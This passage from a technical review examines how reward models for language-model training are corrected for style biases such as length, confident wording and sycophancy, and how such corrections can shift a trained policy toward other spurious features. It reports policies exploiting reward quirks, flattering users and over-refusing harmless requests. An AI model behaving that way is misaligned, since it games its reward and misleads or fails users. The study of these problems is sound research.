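The two largest gains come from benchmarks built from pairs in which style favors the wrong or less popular answer. Making a reward model less sensitive to style raises accuracy on such pairs, even if the model gets no better at judging substance. On Arena-StyleConflict, average accuracy after correction is close to chance. The easy comparisons in RM-Bench, where style favors the right answer, would show the accuracy lost, but the main evaluation leaves them out.

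The results from policy training are somewhat reassuring. When a small Qwen policy was trained with the original reward from a Mistral-7B model, its answers grew from 274 to 331 words. With the corrected reward they averaged 285 words, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. For a small Llama policy, quality was practically the same under both rewards.

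### Reweighting the pairs that teach the bias

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, intervene in the training data by reweighting existing preference pairs rather than writing new answers. They estimate how each pair affects the bias, change its weight accordingly, and retrain the model.

The estimate uses many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model. Suppose the copies that do better on a certain training pair also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. Giving that pair more weight should then improve performance on those comparisons. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a pair with loss $\ell$ expresses this as a covariance across the copies:

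$$\chi = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\; \ell - L)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over the training data. A negative $\chi$ means that more weight on the pair should lower the benchmark loss.

The researchers then choose a target, such as $(2, -1, -2)$, which means a higher loss on easy comparisons and lower losses on normal and hard ones. Leaving aside a correction for overlap between the three losses, a pair's change in weight is proportional to the dot product of its susceptibilities and the target. A pair with susceptibilities $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$ gets $0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4$ and gains weight, while one with $(-0.2, -0.1, 0.1)$ gets $-0.4 + 0.1 - 0.2 = -0.5$ and loses weight. When a weight falls below zero, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, the researchers swap the winning and losing answers.

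They applied this to a Gemma 2 9B reward model and 74,508 training pairs. A second target set separate goals for five subject areas.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three-part target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Target by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

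With the three-part target, accuracy rose 14.2 points on hard comparisons and fell 14.0 on easy ones. This is consistent with less reliance on style but not with better judgment of substance, which should have raised accuracy on the normal comparisons. The subject target had a better balance of gains and losses on RM-Bench but a larger loss on RewardBench 2. RM-Bench is not an independent test because it also supplied the target, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

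The method's advantage is that researchers can trace a side effect to particular training pairs. The three-part target reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy comparisons about harmless requests that sound alarming. Wang, Donoway and Murfet suspected 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, presumably because they look like examples of a preference for length. Restoring their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop in accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 without weakening the gain on hard comparisons.

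Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but the weights can be reused, at least within a model family. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for the 27B version, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. SteerRM takes less compute because it suppresses internal features associated with Markdown and needs no retraining. In its main configuration, it raised accuracy on hard comparisons by up to 10.3 points.

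### The rewriter's style and the list of attributes

Training on rewritten answers can make a reward model rely on a new surface feature in place of the old one. In the length-fixed pairs of Kim and colleagues, the original answer always beats the rewrite, so a reward model could predict the winner by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's phrasing. Crome is less exposed to this problem because its rewrites win when they improve an answer and lose when they worsen it. BiasReducer's training loss has a separate term for changes that all its rewrites share, which should keep those changes out of the directions for length or confidence.

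Crome also relies on a language model to decide what counts as substance, and that model may favor thorough answers. If it lists "depth" as a quality attribute, longer answers will win many of the new pairs, and the training will treat the extra length as part of the substance. Crome still outperformed RRM on average when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the list and the rewrites, so the method does not depend on one particular model, although two language models can have similar biases.

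CIRM and BiasReducer require a list of surface features, so they can miss any feature that nobody thought to include. Reweighting doesn't need a list, but it takes its target from a benchmark, which already determines what counts as style.

Sycophancy is harder to remove than length because agreeing with a user is often correct. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to questions that each reward model already got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models reject correct suggestions more often or causing other harm. In terms of the two-dimensional example, the directions for agreement and correctness are too close together.

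BiasReducer appears to do better with a similar linear edit. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the small Llama policy's sycophancy at 0.11 after training on the original reward and 0.03 after training on the corrected one. The two results may be compatible, since that score does not measure how often the policy also stopped agreeing with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues expect the preference for particular language models' writing to be even harder to correct. A model's phrasing is tied to the content of its responses and varies from prompt to prompt, so they argue that no single direction could represent it. This is a problem for methods that rely on rewrites, because each rewriting model adds its own phrasing.

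## What happens when a policy is trained on a corrected reward

Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed audit set of answers written before the correction. A policy trained on the corrected reward then writes answers that differ from those in the set. Kleinbub and Seitz found a similar weakness in questionnaires, where a correction for faking depends on a pilot group that resembles the actual test-takers. The mismatch is harder to avoid with a reward model because training on the reward changes the answers.

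Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can lead the policy to exploit another. They call this reward bias substitution and support the claim with two theorems, a training experiment and a re-test of two published corrections.

### A length coefficient of zero

To measure how much a reward depends on each surface feature, Lamparth and colleagues use a regression. With $L$ for length and $C$ for confident wording, they choose the weights that make

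$$r \approx g_L L + g_C C$$

as accurate as possible on the audit set. The weight $g_L$ is the reward's linear reliance on length. The correction subtracts the length term:

$$r' = r - g_L L$$

Repeating the regression on the same audit set now gives a weight of exactly zero for length and the same weight as before for confidence.

A correction that brings the weight for length to zero on the audit answers may not do so on other answers. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing beyond that. If the audit answers have 100 to 300 words, the correction subtracts 1 point per 100 words. If the trained policy then writes answers of 300 to 500 words, the corrected reward falls by 1 point for every extra 100 words, although the original reward did not change with length in that range.

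Even when the reward is perfectly linear, correcting it for length can change other features of the policy's answers, because features tend to occur together. Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and the long ones usually hedge. The reward model gives equal bonuses for length and for confident wording, each large enough to triple an answer's weight in the optimal policy before rescaling.

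| Kind of answer | Starting policy | Trained on original reward | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, confident | 40% | 35% | 60% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| Long, hedged | 40% | 35% | 20% |

The share of confident answers is 50% at the start, 62% after training on the original reward and 75% after training on the corrected one. The confidence bonus is the same in both rewards. Confident answers gain from the correction because it removes the length bonus, which had favored long answers, and most long answers hedge. The share of long answers falls to 35%, well below the starting 50%, even though the corrected reward doesn't depend on length.

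The effect reverses for a policy whose long answers usually sound confident. If we swap the starting percentages of confident and hedged answers, the same correction lowers the confident share from 85% to 75%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule behind such shifts. When optimization is weak, training changes the average of any feature $f$ by approximately

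$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, r)}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers to a prompt. It follows that subtracting $g_L L$ from the reward changes the average confidence by about $-g_L\operatorname{Cov}(C, L)/\beta$. The audit set determines $g_L$, but the covariance belongs to the policy.

The effects of strong optimization are harder to predict, because a few answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the shift. For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues show that the average of $f$ changes by exactly $N\operatorname{Cov}(f, U^{N-1})$, where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. With 64 samples, $U^{63}$ is 0.53 for an answer at the 99th percentile but only 0.001 for one at the 90th. The shift therefore depends mainly on which features are common among the very highest-scoring answers.

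Real answers show such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers. But answers were not reliably shorter when the model sided with the person in a separate yes-or-no verdict, so the link depends on how sycophancy is measured.

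### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward (what the developer actually wants) went up or down, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
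|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction that makes answers more accurate but also more flattering is a contaminated success. This outcome is the easiest to mistake for a clean success, because the gain in accuracy is real.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature carried useful information. A developer can investigate by applying the correction at several partial strengths. If any of these gives a better policy than the original reward does, the full correction was too strong. If none does, weakening the correction won't help.

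The outcome can also depend on the audit set. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that includes the square of the targeted feature, so it slopes down at low values of the feature and up at high ones. Changing only the feature's average in the audit set moved the estimated reliance from 1.00 to −1.40. The correction caused harmful substitution with the first estimate, while with the second it added reward for the feature and produced a contaminated success.

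### Why audit scores cannot separate the outcomes

The impossibility theorem states that no score computed on the audit set alone can distinguish among success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it is computed using the true reward of every audit answer. The theorem applies to accuracy on preference pairs, correlations with length, and benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench.

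The proof describes four situations that differ only in the starting policy and have identical audit scores but different outcomes. In each, the reward is $L + C + Q$, where $C$ is confidence and $Q$ is correctness, which is also the true reward. The three features are unrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes $L$, leaving $C + Q$. If the starting policy's features follow a normal distribution with variances of 1, and $\beta = 1$, the correction changes average confidence by $-\operatorname{Cov}(L,C)$ and average correctness by $-\operatorname{Cov}(L,Q)$.

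| Cov(L, C) | Cov(L, Q) | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit set, the reward and the correction are the same in every row, so every audit score is too.

The published proof has +0.5 in place of the two −0.5s in the first column, which makes the second spurious feature fall instead of rise. This fall still counts as substitution because the definition includes a change in either direction. A policy that became less overconfident and slightly less accurate would therefore be a case of "harmful substitution", even though it had not exchanged one bias for another. Reversing the sign, as in the table, shows that the theorem also holds in the worrying case, where the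 second feature rises.

The theorem proves that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do. It also relies on an audit set that differs from the starting policy's own answers. A developer who samples the audit answers from the starting policy and knows $\beta$ can estimate what the trained policy will do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

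Rankings also don't reflect changes in the scale of the reward, which affect the policy in the same way as changes in $\beta$. Corrections often change the scale, sometimes increasing it. In one of the paper's examples, subtracting the targeted feature raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2.00, because that feature had been partly canceling the others. The larger scale alone then makes the policy change more. Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread, so that a developer can tell this effect from a real change in what gets rewarded.

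By the companion theorem, a developer can determine the outcome by measuring both policies' answers, if the measurements show how the true reward and every other spurious feature changed between the two policies. The proof is little more than looking up the right cell in the table of outcomes, but the measurements are hard to obtain. Nobody has a complete list of spurious features, so Lamparth and colleagues say that a developer can at most claim "no substitution within the measured panel". They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more starting policies.

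### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted a fixed length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from the reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run, on prompts from UltraFeedback.

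To measure stated confidence, they asked the policy 1,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it state the probability that each of its answers was right. The table's fourth row gives the chance that a right answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one. The last row measures sycophancy as the share of right answers that the policy changed to wrong ones when the user questioned them.

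| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Right answer has higher confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the stronger penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers, got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Sycophancy showed no clear trend. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both.

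It is less clear that the policy replaced length with confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase comes from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism: hedges add words, and this reward model strongly penalized hedging in the earlier experiments, so dropping hedges would raise the reward in two ways. But they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policy's answers. The mechanism also doesn't explain why the policy lost accuracy on trivia.

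The experiment is also a harsh test of length correction, because there was little length bias to correct. Training without a penalty added only 12 tokens, and Skywork-Llama-8B already penalized padding in math solutions. The stronger penalty pushed answers 22 tokens below their starting length of 192. The milder one left them at 188 tokens, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were at or near the smallest that four seeds can detect. A developer could reasonably conclude that penalties stronger than the bias are dangerous without concluding that all length corrections are dangerous.

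The size of the damage is uncertain too. With the stronger penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 without a penalty. The researchers tested one small policy with one reward model and one set of prompts. They tracked only the features they chose, so the policy may have changed in ways they did not measure. A policy could also become more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, which would make it much less useful without changing its average confidence.

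Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues trained three larger policies with a similar length penalty. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. This is further evidence that a policy can develop other problems under a length penalty, but the study did not measure whether refusals were more common with the penalty than without it. In image classification, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

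### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two earlier corrections. Huang and colleagues fit a curve to estimate the average reward for an answer's length, then subtract that average from the reward. Fein and colleagues use a projection to remove a length direction from the reward model's internal state. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and used five reward models to choose the best, with and without each correction.

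On AlpacaEval prompts, the fitted curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This figure pools answers to all prompts, but best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. A small example shows how different the two can be:

| Question | Length in words | Original reward | After subtracting 0.006 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
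| 1 | 200 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 500 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The original reward doesn't favor the longer answer to either question. But question 2 has longer answers and higher rewards, so a regression on all four answers gives a slope of 0.006 per word. Subtracting this length effect brings the pooled correlation to exactly zero, but it also creates a length bias in the comparisons that matter, those between answers to the same question, by giving the shorter answer the higher reward both times.

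Something similar happened in the re-test. These are the average correlations between reward and length within a prompt, and the length-controlled win rates of the selected answers against those the uncorrected reward model selected:

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, curve | Correlation, projection | Win rate, curve | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
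| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After correction with the fitted curve, all four newer reward models favored shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K math questions, the error went the other way, and all five models preferred longer solutions after the correction. Average accuracy on GSM8K was 62.1% with the original rewards, 61.2% with the curve and 62.8% with the projection. The largest drop in accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, for the AllenAI model with the curve.

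The projection did better overall, but a small correlation within prompts did not guarantee better answers either. For the AllenAI model, the projection brought that correlation almost to zero and produced the lowest win rate in the table. The direction it removed may have carried some information about quality.

The re-test shows that the usual audit figure can look excellent while the reward's length preference gets worse where selection happens. It doesn't show substitution, because the researchers did not measure other features of the selected answers. Most of the differences in win rate are small. The researchers used the curve at its standard strength and did not try weaker versions. Fein and Lamparth worked on both the re-test and the projection method, so the comparison between the two corrections is not independent. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, policies trained on the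 corrected reward had clearly higher win rates.

Fitting the correction within prompts would address the pooling problem. Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of their regression that first subtracts each prompt's average reward and average length. In the four-answer example, the slope would then be zero and the rewards would not change.

### What earlier papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning, and concluded that none reported enough to establish a clean success:

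- Five methods lowered quality in at least one setting. For two of them, the fitted curve and the projection, the evidence comes from the re-test.
- Twelve papers reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other spurious features.
- Thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on policy quality.

A few of the twelve tracked something besides quality. For instance, Crome's evaluation included refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common with Crome than with the ordinary reward model.

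One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. It lowered the win rate for summaries from about 56% to about 45% at $\beta = 0.05$. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

The survey applies a demanding standard of its own. A paper can fail to show a clean success and still describe a useful method. Many developers would accept slightly more flattering answers in exchange for a large gain in accuracy. The survey's more practical finding is that no paper measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length penalty is especially likely to affect.

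### Does benchmark accuracy predict policy quality?

The theoretical blind spot would matter less in practice if accuracy on an audit set predicted policy quality well. The most systematic test that Lamparth and colleagues cite is a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. They optimized a policy against each model and used the other reward models in turn as the standard of quality. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Collecting more answers per prompt for the benchmark raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

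With correlations this high, a benchmark is useful for rejecting poor reward models. But reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that differed substantially in quality, and a correction usually changes accuracy by only a few points. The study also varied random noise in the labels, which may be easier to detect with a benchmark than a change in which surface feature the reward favors.

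Two smaller comparisons support the same conclusion. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained policies with four reward models. The model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points, with one run each, so chance could explain the order. In 2023, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to respond more consistently to small changes in instructions. Its accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy significantly more useful (57.8% compared with 50.9%). Relying on the audit score can therefore also lead a developer to discard a correction that works.
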